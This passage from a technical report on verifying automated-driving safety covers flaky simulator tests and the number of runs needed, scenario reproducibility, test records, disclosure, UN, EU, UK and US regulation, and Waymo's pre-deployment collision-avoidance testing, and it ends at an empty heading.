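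Running each test only once hid many failures. Pylot broke the rule on distance from other vehicles in 66 tests when a failure in any of ten runs counted, but in only 19 when each test was run once. According to the study, the verdict on this rule changed between runs in 64 tests, so almost none of the 66 failed every time.

The equivalent counts for CARLA's autopilot contradict each other. Amini and colleagues report that 645 tests broke the same rule at least once in ten runs and that only 66 had verdicts that changed between runs. The other 579 should have failed in every run, yet single runs found no failures. The Pylot and BeamNG counts don't have this problem and are safer to rely on.

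*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on how it defined a failure, and that the researchers left them out of their dataset. Excluding flaky tests is convenient for training software to predict test results, but it would be a bad rule for a safety case because it removes the tests in which the vehicle crashes only sometimes.

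Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found physically impossible runs in only one, where the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. Only that test should be discarded. In 11 others, vehicles became unstable, for example by spinning round, and in the remaining 28, every run looked like plausible driving.

Osikowicz and colleagues learned of this study after finishing their own, so their results are an independent check on it. They used CARLA 0.9.10.1 with TransFuser++, a successor to Transfuser, and cut the routes of a popular public benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes. They ran each scenario ten times, and 40 of them (31%) gave more than one result, including 12 that gave at least three. The number of collisions with other vehicles varied most, while the number with pedestrians did not vary.

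The 31% isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table. Osikowicz and colleagues counted a scenario as potentially flaky if the number of violations changed, so a scenario would count if the car ran one red light in one run and two in another, even though the car failed both times. They attribute the differences to CARLA because they had frozen the driving network's weights and could control its randomness. This is plausible, but they did not test the network separately, and calculations on graphics processors can also vary between runs. They used an old version of CARLA, and they note that the developers claim newer releases are more deterministic.

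In MetaDrive, none of the 200 scenarios gave a different result when repeated, and every vehicle followed the same path each time once the researchers had worked around the reset fault. This shows that flaky results are avoidable in at least some simulators. It doesn't establish that MetaDrive is the better simulator for testing, because the scenes had no pedestrians or cyclists and the driving software was simpler.

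### How many runs are enough?

If a vehicle fails a scenario in 10% of runs, a single run will show a pass 90% of the time. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) = 28.4,

which rounds up to 29. This is the same calculation as for test miles, applied to one scenario.

| Share of runs that fail | Chance that one run passes | Chance that ten runs all pass | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
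|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 299 |

Both flakiness studies repeated each test ten times. Ten repeats detect most tests that fail half the time but few that fail once in a hundred, so both studies probably underestimate how many tests are flaky.

A tester should report the number of runs along with the failure rate. One failure in ten and 30 in 300 are both 10%, but the 95% confidence interval is 0.3% to 45% for the smaller sample and about 7% to 14% for the larger. Without the number of runs, an outsider can't tell whether a different result contradicts the original. For example, the developer might see no failures in ten runs and the outsider two in ten. Even if the true rate is the same for both, there is a 24% chance that two failures in 20 runs would both be in the outsider's ten. If the developer saw none in 100 and the outsider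 saw 20 in 100, the equivalent chance would be below one in a million, and the difference would need an explanation.

Flaky tests also make whole catalogues confusing to rerun, because different scenarios can fail each time even when the number of failures stays about the same. Suppose 60 scenarios in a catalogue each fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail. Two passes through the catalogue will each give about six failures, but they will probably have at most one failed scenario in common.

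A developer who changes the software and reruns only the six failed scenarios will see about five of them pass even if the change did nothing. To show that a fix worked, the developer has to repeat each failed scenario enough times that an unchanged system would almost certainly have failed again.

If the simulator has deliberate randomness, each of the 29 runs must use a different seed, or together they may count as only one test. If verdicts change even with the same seed, the tester should repeat the runs on a lightly loaded computer. Failures that disappear there may be due to the test equipment, and the failure rate would then be a poor measure of how the car performs.

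Repeating every test takes a lot of computing time. A Transfuser test took Amini and colleagues 12 minutes on average, so 29 runs of each of 1,000 tests would occupy one computer for about eight months. They trained software to predict from a single run which tests are flaky. It scored between 82% and 96% for three of their setups, on a scale where 100% means no missed flaky tests and no false alarms. A developer could use such predictions to choose which tests to repeat. For a quick check of a new setup, Osikowicz and colleagues suggest at least 30 random scenarios with ten runs each, which would take about 25 hours at five minutes per run.

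### One scenario file in two simulators

An outsider who rebuilds the tests in another simulator usually starts from the developer's scenario files. If these are in OpenSCENARIO DSL, two tools can follow the same file and still run different tests. In the overtaking example by Bartocci and colleagues, which allows a starting gap of 10 to 20 metres, one tool might choose 11 metres and the other 19. The outsider therefore also needs the exact positions and movements from the developer's runs.

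OpenSCENARIO XML specifies more of the details, but two simulators can still treat them differently. Suppose the other car has to start its lane change when the gap reaches 20 metres. A simulator checks the gap once per step, so at the closing speed in the cut-in example, the lane change may start up to 35 cm late with 0.05-second steps and up to 69 cm late with 0.1-second steps.

A misunderstanding about how to measure the gap would be much more serious. Suppose the scenario specifies a 12-metre gap between two cars, each 4.5 metres long. If one team measures between bumpers and the other between the cars' centres, the second team leaves only 7.5 metres between bumpers. With a one-second reaction and braking at 6 m/s², the automated vehicle avoids the collision in the first team's simulator but crashes in the second's. An outsider should compare the other car's recorded path in both simulators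 before comparing verdicts.

Once the inputs match, a second simulator can help identify results that depend on the first. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes combining the results of several simulators, on the reasoning that a verdict is less likely to be flaky if two simulators agree on it. This makes sense for finding faults, since engineers waste less time on failures that occur in only one simulator.

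When two simulators both pass a system in a scenario, their agreement is weaker evidence for a safety case than it looks, because they may share the same errors. If each simulator wrongly passes 20% of real failures and their errors are independent, both will wrongly pass only 4%. But if neither simulates low sun, for example, they may wrongly pass the same 20%, and the second simulator then adds no evidence. Scenarios on which the simulators disagree are still useful as good candidates for a track test.

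### What the record has to contain

The table below gives an illustrative record for the cut-in with a 12-metre gap.

| Item | Example | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software and neural network | Version 4.2, with the network's weights | A small update can change the result |
| Scenario file and parameter values | 110 and 85 km/h, 12 m between bumpers | A range or an unclear term allows different tests |
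| Seeds | 1 to 30, one per run | Engineers can replay a particular failure |
| Simulator build and settings | Version, maps, 0.05 s steps, synchronous mode | Chance and colleagues found that results changed with the version |
| Hardware | Processor, graphics card, drivers, load during each run | Timing depends on them |
| Acceptance criterion, with date | No contact in any of 30 runs, fixed before the first run | Otherwise the developer could choose it after seeing the results |
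| Raw traces | Position and speed of every road user, ten times a second | The outsider can recalculate the verdict |
| Every run | 27 passes, 3 failures, and 2 runs in which the simulator crashed | The developer can't report only the good runs |

The last row needs particular care. If a simulator crashes and the tester restarts the run, the record should include the crashed run, since whatever crashed the simulator might also have caused a failure. The record should also include earlier attempts at a test, so that readers can see how many there were. Two of the people Song and colleagues interviewed described external certification tests, which companies may have to repeat or reschedule after a failure.

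Position traces for 20 road users over a 20-second run take up roughly 130 kilobytes, or 13 gigabytes for 100,000 runs. Camera images from the same runs could easily fill 100 terabytes. A developer could keep the images for all failures and a random sample of passes, and regenerate the rest from their seeds when someone asks, but regeneration works only if the simulator is deterministic.

Publishing raw data also helps people who can't run the tests themselves. *SensoDat* (2024) is a public set of sensor data from simulated driving tests. Researchers who can rerun the tests can compare their own data with it.

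Someone could also tamper with the record. Singh and colleagues list attacks on the test environment and its evidence among the threats testers should consider. A simple precaution is to calculate a hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and give it to an outside party on the day of the test. An outsider can then confirm that nobody has changed the files since. The hash can't show whether the record was false from the start, so the outsider still has to rerun a sample of the tests.

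### Published or hidden scenarios?

Anyone can check public scenarios for mistakes. Osikowicz and colleagues found the barrier bug because the benchmark was public, and they reported the bug to the benchmark's maintainers. In a hidden test, the bug might have remained for years, and developers would have had no way to show that the test had caused a failure. Hidden scenarios can also be impossible to pass, like the robot layouts mentioned earlier that had gaps narrower than the robot.

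Developers can tune their software to public scenarios, even without meaning to. If engineers work on the vehicle until it passes all 500 published cut-ins, those passes no longer show how well it handles cut-ins in general. Suppose the vehicle then fails 10 of 200 hidden cut-ins from the same parameter ranges. If it were equally good at both sets, the chance of all ten failures falling in the hidden set would be about three in a million. The hidden tests reveal the tuning and give a usable estimate of the failure rate, 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 9%.

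Hidden test scenarios are effectively public once the developer learns that the vehicle failed them, so the tester needs new ones after a few rounds. The tester can slow this down by reporting only the total score, but then engineers can't fix what went wrong.

For most purposes, it is probably best to publish the logical scenarios, the parameter ranges, the sampling method and the acceptance criteria, and hide only the concrete values. The tester draws these values after the developer has handed over a fixed version of the software, and publishes them after the test. If the tester draws 200 concrete cut-ins at random from 100,000, the developer can prepare only by making the vehicle good at cut-ins generally, which is the purpose of the test. Afterwards, anyone can check whether the 200 were fair, and these scenarios can be added to the public catalogue.

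The compromise doesn't cover kinds of scenario missing from the published list, because drawing new values doesn't add new kinds. To check for such gaps, a tester has to keep a few entire functional scenarios hidden and accept complaints that they were unreasonable.

### When the software is a trade secret

Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish their driving software, and some of the four checks need less of it than others. An outsider can re-analyse the logs of a cut-in with only the vehicles' movements and the acceptance criterion, which reveal little about how the software works. A rerun needs the software, but a compiled program may be enough, as it was in the ACAS X tests.

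An outsider can also test the software remotely, by sending scenarios to the developer's computers and getting traces back. The developer keeps the software, but also sees every test and could run a different version from the one on the road. The outsider can reduce the risk of a different version by asking for a hash of the running software and comparing it with one taken from a production vehicle. If the tests need to stay hidden from the developer, it is safer for a third party that both sides trust to hold the software and run the scenarios.

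Physical tests need more cooperation. An engineer at a testing company told Song and colleagues that vehicles may need extra cameras, positioning equipment and special devices to read their internal signals before a full-vehicle test. An outsider can film a braking test without the manufacturer's help, but will struggle to tell whether late braking came from late detection of the obstacle or a late decision to brake.

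The EU's AI Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test systems under a public authority's supervision and the process ends with a report. Singh and colleagues cite legal scholars who warn against treating participation as proof that a system is safe. The same caution applies to tests done under a private confidentiality agreement, since "independently tested" means little if the tester isn't allowed to publish what happened.

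The developer and the outside tester should agree before the first run on what the tester may publish. The developer can reasonably keep source code, network weights and internal signals secret. The tester should be free to publish the claim, the version tested, the acceptance criterion, the number of runs and every failure. If the developer can veto publication, readers may see only the tests that went well, and they can't correct for the missing ones without knowing how many there were.

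## What do regulators and independent assessors check?

A government can keep a vehicle off the road until the developer hands over its logs and software, while an outside researcher can only ask for them. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for international vehicle standards, adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which both cover automated driving. They share a technical basis but differ in legal force.

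Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Under that agreement, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval for each vehicle type, and members recognise each other's approvals. The global technical regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template, with each country deciding whether and how to put it into law.

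Regulation 185 is not in force yet. Under the United Nations notice of 30 July, it will count as adopted and take effect after six months, on about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object. Members can accept it but choose not to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of "roughly one month" after the June vote, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

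The global technical regulation needed only the June vote. Twelve members, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for it and three abstained, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that catalogues UN documents on vehicle rules. Each member is now expected to begin adopting some or all of it. A member that finds it can't do so must explain why in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

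### What the authority receives

Japan's representative told the forum in March that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The manufacturer must show that its vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the authority reviews four kinds of evidence.

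| Evidence | What the manufacturer provides | What this evidence alone can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Procedures for managing safety from design to the end of service | Whether the vehicle drives safely |
| Tests | Results from simulation, tracks and public roads | Whether the scenarios cover enough |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence for each automated driving feature | Whether the developer left out awkward evidence |
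| Monitoring | Reports of serious events and trends after deployment | Anything about the vehicle before deployment |

The authority audits the management system because it can't examine every software update. Suppose a car brakes late for a cyclist. An auditor could ask who received the report, whether anyone added the situation to the catalogue, and which tests the engineers reran after the fix. If nobody can answer, the authority has little reason to trust the next update, even if the current version did well in its tests.

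The authority can also look for scenarios the manufacturer missed. A proposal of 27 April by the engineering society SAE, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors name missing scenarios and ask for more test evidence. In the cut-in example, an assessor who noticed that the catalogue had no motorcycle towing a trailer could request that scenario. The assessor and the manufacturer would first agree on how to test it, and the manufacturer would then provide the evidence.

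Under Regulation 185, the approval authority that receives the application makes the decision. In January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's paragraph on authorities' competence also applied to countries that only accept another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This arrangement saves dozens of countries from reviewing the same safety case, but one authority's mistake can put the vehicle on roads in many of them. A manufacturer that can choose where to apply has a reason to choose a lenient authority.

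### What the authority tests itself

In confirmatory tests, the authority checks the manufacturer's claims against the vehicle. The European Commission proposed in April that assessors choose scenarios based on the driving feature, its operational design domain (ODD), the system description and the claims in the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the tests could take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. Testing outside the ODD makes sense because a motorway system that is used on a city street still has to detect that it is outside its ODD and respond safely.

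On 25 April, SAE proposed narrowing the purpose of confirmatory testing to verifying that the manufacturer's own testing was "accurate", a word that replaces "trustworthy" in the earlier wording. The proposal exempts real-world tests that nobody can replicate precisely, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On this reading, an assessor who wants a new scenario should ask the manufacturer for it before confirmatory testing begins. This is a weaker check because the manufacturer would run the most inconvenient tests itself.

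An authority can't estimate risk from a handful of tests, even if it can choose the scenarios freely. If it runs 20 independent tests drawn at random, its chance of seeing at least one failure is as follows:

| True share of tests that the vehicle fails | Chance that 20 tests reveal a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Twenty tests would probably expose a manufacturer that reports almost no failures when the real rate is 10%. But they would probably miss a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which can still be far too high for a scenario the vehicle encounters several times an hour.

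GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes a procedure for when a vehicle appears to fail. The assessor sends the results to the manufacturer, which runs the same tests. If its results are consistent with the assessor's, the manufacturer has to develop a remedy and provide evidence for it. If not, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on next steps.

This procedure is fair to a manufacturer whose vehicle failed because of a badly placed dummy, but it works poorly for intermittent failures. A vehicle that fails a scenario in 10% of runs will usually pass a single rerun, and the manufacturer can then say it couldn't reproduce the problem. The guidance should ask for the 29 runs calculated earlier, or at least require both sides to report how many runs they made.

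### Monitoring after approval

Once the vehicle is on the road, the manufacturer must promptly notify the authority of critical occurrences, follow up with short-term reports on serious events, and report periodically on wider trends. The vehicle must also store data that investigators can use after a crash.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American non-profit that tests products, supports this structure but suggests that reports also record whether the vehicle was outside its ODD, whether a relevant system failed, whether someone was assisting the vehicle remotely, and how many miles the fleet drove with the system active. The mileage matters most for comparisons, because without it five crashes in a million miles would look the same as five in 100 million.

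Crashes are rare, so regulators also want warning signs that appear sooner. The European Commission tested some candidate measures on an American dataset of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports scores of 0.883 for a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for time to collision. The score is the probability that the measure rates a random crash as more dangerous than a random piece of normal driving, so 0.5 would be guessing and 1 perfect. Both measures are useful, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most alerts would still be false alarms. Automated vehicles may also give different warning signs before a crash than the human drivers in the dataset did.

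### Unfinished guidance

Much of the practical detail will be in the guidance document rather than the regulations. Under UNECE's timetable, the forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the May draft was meant to help people apply the rules without adding obligations, so an authority can't use it to demand anything the regulation doesn't require.

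Several groups are working on gaps. A workshop on putting the rules into practice first met on 15 October, and a new task force will deal with the exchange of information about scenarios. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group want tighter rules for handing control back to a person. Britain has asked how a vehicle should perform when expected remote help doesn't arrive.

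Japan wants the group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. Its concerns include how to reproduce these systems' behaviour and find the cause of an accident, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the track tests with the pedestrian dummy, Fremont and colleagues could trace unsafe runs to detection, prediction or planning because Apollo handled these separately. That would be much harder with a single network, and a safety case could no longer argue for each component in turn.

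### The EU's fixed tests for parking

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has set binding EU rules since August 2022. Manufacturers could use them only for small series of up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. An amendment that took effect on 24 March 2026 begins to lift this limit, but only for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself and returns to its user.

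The European Commission allowed unlimited numbers of vehicles but, in exchange, added a list of physical situations to test. Testers place an object in the car's path in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or just past the foot of a ramp. They also cover a sensor, cut the wireless connection, disable a sensor's data link and create a fault in the car park's equipment. The manufacturer selects the scenarios that fit its operational design domain (ODD), and the approval authority can add others and sets the pass/fail criteria.

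The collision requirement is unusually strict because the car must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its direction of travel, without the allowances the EU makes for other automated vehicles in critical situations. No vehicle could meet this rule on a motorway, but it is more realistic in a car park because the manufacturer can lower the speed. At 30 km/h, the maximum allowed, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop. At 10 km/h it needs about 2 metres. It still could not stop for a person who steps out one metre ahead, so the authority will need to use some judgement.

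The weak point of these tests is that the manufacturer specifies the test object. The amendment calls it the "smallest relevant object" and defines it as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A manufacturer whose car detects only people taller than one metre could specify a one-metre dummy, and the tests would not show what the car does when a toddler crawls across its path. An authority that noticed this could add a smaller object, but one that only followed the list would be testing the car against the manufacturer's own description of its limits.

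Fully automated vehicles for other uses are still subject to the small-series limit. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon after the June vote, which would give manufacturers another route to approval.

### Britain's careful driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to publish a statement of the principles it will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. The draft requires vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The National Law Review (2026) lists ten principles for reaching that level, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards in advance, behaving predictably and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

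The choice of human driver for comparison can decide whether a vehicle passes. Suppose that human drivers average three crashes per million miles and careful ones have one. A vehicle with two crashes per million miles is safer than average but fails the British standard. Under the draft, data on human drivers should come from comparable places and circumstances and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This stops a developer from making its vehicle look safer by including drunk drivers in the comparison. The figures will be hard to produce because, although police records may show which crashes involved a drunk or distracted driver, nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover.

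The principle about particular groups also means that a developer needs separate estimates for cyclists, pedestrians and others. A vehicle could halve total injuries while hitting more cyclists than human drivers do, and an overall crash rate would hide this. Each separate estimate is less certain because it is based on fewer events.

None of the ten principles sets a number. techUK welcomes this choice in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026) but asks for further guidance to make the statement clear. techUK represents technology companies, which benefit from flexible rules, so its request for more guidance is more telling than its approval. As of October, the government had yet to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. A consultation on the rest of the regulatory framework should follow around the turn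 of the year.

### America's missing test

The United States has no approval step. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects after the vehicles are on the road. No federal standard specifically covers the safety of automated driving, so manufacturers have little to certify about the driving itself.

NHTSA has started to update its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on possible chapters, including one on system capabilities and "behavioural competencies", the driving skills a vehicle needs, such as giving way to an ambulance. Other chapters would cover safety cases, remote assistance and testing methods. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and could be extended. NHTSA plans to release drafts of individual chapters before combining them. So far the plan lists topics but no pass marks,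 and the finished guidance would still be voluntary.

AAMVA (2026), the association of American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supports the UN model and prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. Consumer Reports warns against adopting the model's safety case without outside review. The safety case would then be an "unreviewed self-attestation", and the manufacturer alone would decide whether its vehicle was safe enough. Consumer Reports asks for independent verification, by NHTSA or other experts, and for objective criteria that define what it means to match a careful driver. This criticism is hard to answer under the American system, because the UN rules depend on an authority that can refuse approval before deployment.

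### An independent review of Aurora's argument

The United States has no approval authority for autonomous vehicles, but developers can hire a reviewer. The main standard for such reviews is UL 4600, which the standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It requires a developer to write a safety case and provides long lists of topics the case must address, so that a reviewer can notice what is missing. It also calls for independent assessment. It sets no minimum driving score, and a reviewer can assess a vehicle against it without running any tests.

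In 2026 the safety company Edge Case spent three months reviewing the safety case of Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, and examined a sample of the evidence. Aurora had begun carrying freight in Texas without a human driver in 2025, so the review came too late to inform the decision to start.

Sampling is reasonable, since nobody could check every test result and document in three months. Its findings depend on how the reviewers chose the sample. Suppose a safety case relies on 1,000 pieces of evidence, ten of them seriously wrong. A random sample of 50 would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and the reviewers would need to check about 260 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reviewers who pick the evidence behind the most important claims will probably do better, but they can't use the result to estimate how many errors remain in the rest. To judge such a review, a reader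 needs to know how many items the reviewers examined, who chose them and what errors the reviewers found.

Aurora's chief executive also sits on Edge Case's board. The companies say he had no part in the review, but the reviewers still knew that a critical report would be about a board member's company. Outsiders can't measure whether this affected the result. The review is better evidence than no review, since people who did not build the vehicle examined the argument, but it should count for less than one by an assessor with no such tie.

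Official approvals have a milder version of the same problem. European manufacturers usually pay the technical services that test their vehicles, but a public authority appoints those services and makes the final decision.

### The Michigan driving test

Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan, whose cut-in tests appeared earlier, assess the vehicle in two parts, without considering the developer's argument. The Driver Licensing Test uses controlled scenarios to check whether the vehicle has basic skills, such as responding to a cut-in. In the Driving Intelligence Test, the vehicle drives among simulated road users who react to it, and the researchers estimate how often it crashes.

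They tested Autoware on both parts, in simulation and at the university's Mcity test track. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios in the licensing test. The crash rate given earlier, about three per 1,000 miles, comes from the other part.

The licensing test and the crash rate make up for each other's weaknesses. A developer learns from the licensing test which skills are missing, but passing all 14 scenarios would not show how often the vehicle gets into trouble elsewhere. The crash rate covers a wider range of situations, including ones that no tester thought to script, but engineers can't tell from a single number what to fix. Another laboratory could also run the same tests on another vehicle, which is impossible with a safety case written for one company's lorry.

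Two limitations keep this from being a ready-made approval test. Liu and colleagues left out errors in detecting other vehicles, as noted earlier. They also needed no permission to test Autoware because it is public, whereas a company with a commercial robotaxi would have to hand over its software or connect its vehicle to the university's simulator. The bad result is evidence about Autoware and shows that the assessment can find serious problems, but it is no guide to the safety of commercial robotaxis.

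### Flexible arguments or fixed pass marks?

All these rules involve a dispute over whether to give every vehicle the same fixed test, as in the Michigan tests, or to let each developer make a safety case based on the hazards of its own vehicle, as in the Aurora review.

Supporters of safety cases are right that tests should fit the vehicle and where it operates. A lorry on a Texas motorway and a shuttle on a university campus need different tests, and a list that suited both would probably be too easy for each. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the UN approach with a single "bright-line performance metric". Any such metric would be hard to verify. A limit on deaths per mile, for example, would require hundreds of millions of miles of evidence before the first sale.

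Fixed tests also encourage developers to prepare for the test instead of for real driving. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution only while it lasted. Tuning a driving system on a published list of scenarios can have a similar effect, even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat.

However, a developer who writes a flexible safety case chooses the claims, the evidence and often the standard for judging them. In the cut-in with an 8-metre gap, a developer who assumes a driver with slower reactions can excuse a collision that another developer has to count. Two developers can therefore use different standards and both report that their vehicles cause no preventable collisions, so a buyer could not tell from the reports which vehicle is safer.

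A safety case can fail even with an outside reviewer if everyone involved expects to find the system safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case's writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as a documentation exercise and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. The project's independent adviser also missed it.

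Fixed criteria can also be wrong. The first driver model in UN Regulation 157, for example, reacts too slowly to fast cut-ins. Olleja and colleagues were able to discover this because the model was public. If it had been in one company's confidential safety case, outsiders could not have checked it, and the mistake might have gone uncorrected for the life of the vehicle.

This suggests combining common tests with a safety case. Cut-ins, pedestrians crossing and emergency braking occur in many operational design domains, so an authority can set common scenarios and pass marks for them, and draw the exact test values only after the developer has submitted its software. Passing would be a minimum requirement, and the safety case would cover whatever is particular to the vehicle, such as how a lorry stops safely on a motorway with no hard shoulder. The EU's parking rules come closest to this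 arrangement, but they let the manufacturer choose a test object that should be fixed.

Setting common pass marks will take years, since authorities don't yet agree on a driver model. In the meantime, an authority could require developers to register their acceptance criteria before testing and publish them after approval. Each developer could still choose criteria that suit its vehicle, but anyone could see that one company assumes a driver who reacts in half a second and another assumes one who needs a full second.

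## Has testing before deployment predicted behaviour on the road?

Once a developer's cars carry passengers, their crashes and recalls provide a check on its safety case that doesn't depend on criteria the developer chose. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi operator, is the best company to examine because it has published both its test methods and how many miles its cars have driven without a human driver. Other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

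### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes tests that Waymo ran before it offered driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests cover situations where another road user does something surprising and the Waymo car must brake or swerve urgently. They leave out conflicts that the Waymo car starts and failures such as a broken sensor, which Waymo examines by other methods.

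To build the catalogue, engineers combined types of road user, manoeuvre, road layout and traffic signal, then removed combinations that fell outside the operational design domain (ODD) or couldn't lead to a conflict. They compared the rest with national crash databases and recordings of everyday driving. For San Francisco and central Phoenix, they started from the catalogue for Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo already operated, and looked for differences in the new areas. These had eight to nine times as many pedestrians, so the engineers added scenarios such as a person breaking out of a crowd or jumping from the back of a double-parked lorry. The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, almost half of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

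Waymo compares its software with a simulated driver called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". This driver is sober and never looks away, so it is better than any real person over a whole journey. Its response time depends on how quickly the surprising event develops:

response time = a + b × (time from the start of the event to its end).

This avoids the fixed delay that Olleja and colleagues criticised in the UN driver model. Waymo uses a smaller *a* for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the standard stricter. The simulated driver also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo counts only the best outcome. Kusano and colleagues don't publish the value of *a*, so an outsider can't reproduce the pass mark.

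The scenarios fall into 35 groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path, and two larger groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. In every group, the software must have no more collisions than NIEON, and no more crashes likely to cause serious injury than NIEON has. To check that a group could distinguish good driving from bad, Waymo ran NIEON with several response times. If slower reactions didn't cause significantly more crashes, Waymo added scenarios.

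The software passed in every group. But because the rule compares totals, software can pass even if it crashes in scenarios where an attentive driver wouldn't. Suppose NIEON crashes in 40 of a group's 400 scenarios and the software crashes in 38, including 15 that NIEON avoids. The software passes, although a rule based on preventable crashes would count 15 failures. Kusano and colleagues reply that it isn't practical to beat NIEON in every variation, partly because NIEON always gets the best of three manoeuvres. That is reasonable, but they don't publish each group's scores, so readers can't tell whether the software passed easily or narrowly.

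Before each launch, Waymo also repeats about 70 of the scenarios with the same software on a track. It requires the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. This guards against a simulator that is too optimistic overall, but the track tests use soft pedestrian and cyclist dummies, so they provide little evidence about conflicts with other vehicles.

The most useful evidence comes from Waymo's check of its catalogue's coverage. Waymo reviewed 419 occasions on which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided with a road user who behaved unexpectedly. The catalogue had no equivalent scenario for 106 of them (25%). In 46 of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers hadn't included. Waymo then added the missing scenarios. The sample contains only cases the car would have failed, which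 are the most important ones for a catalogue to include, so the 25% doesn't apply to traffic in general.

The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur on the road, and Kusano and colleagues say the tests aren't meant to predict a crash rate. To predict crash rates, Waymo uses "simulated deployments", in which new software drives through large amounts of recorded traffic. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company combines its methods before a launch. Waymo does not appear to have published crash rates from its simulated deployments alongside the rates its cars later had on the road.

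*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to showing whether testing predicts behaviour on the road. It lists each real collision from a period of testing, and each contact that simulation predicted would have happened if the test driver had not taken over. This disclosure was unusually open, but nobody can check the predicted contacts because the test drivers took over.

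### Replaying fatal crashes

In 2021, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017 and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the people involved. In 52 simulations the software replaced the road user who had started the conflict, and in 39 it replaced the one who had to respond.

| Waymo's software replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
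|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The 52 avoided crashes are limited evidence of skill. For example, any software that stops at red lights will avoid a crash that a driver caused by running one. The 39 responses are a better test, but NIEON also does well in the responding role. According to Kusano and colleagues, a later study of reconstructed fatal crashes found that NIEON prevented 84% of the risk of serious injury. The simulations used artificial sensor data and recreated crashes that human drivers had, so they couldn't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

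In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. This is a weakness that later appeared on the road too.

### What the crash record shows

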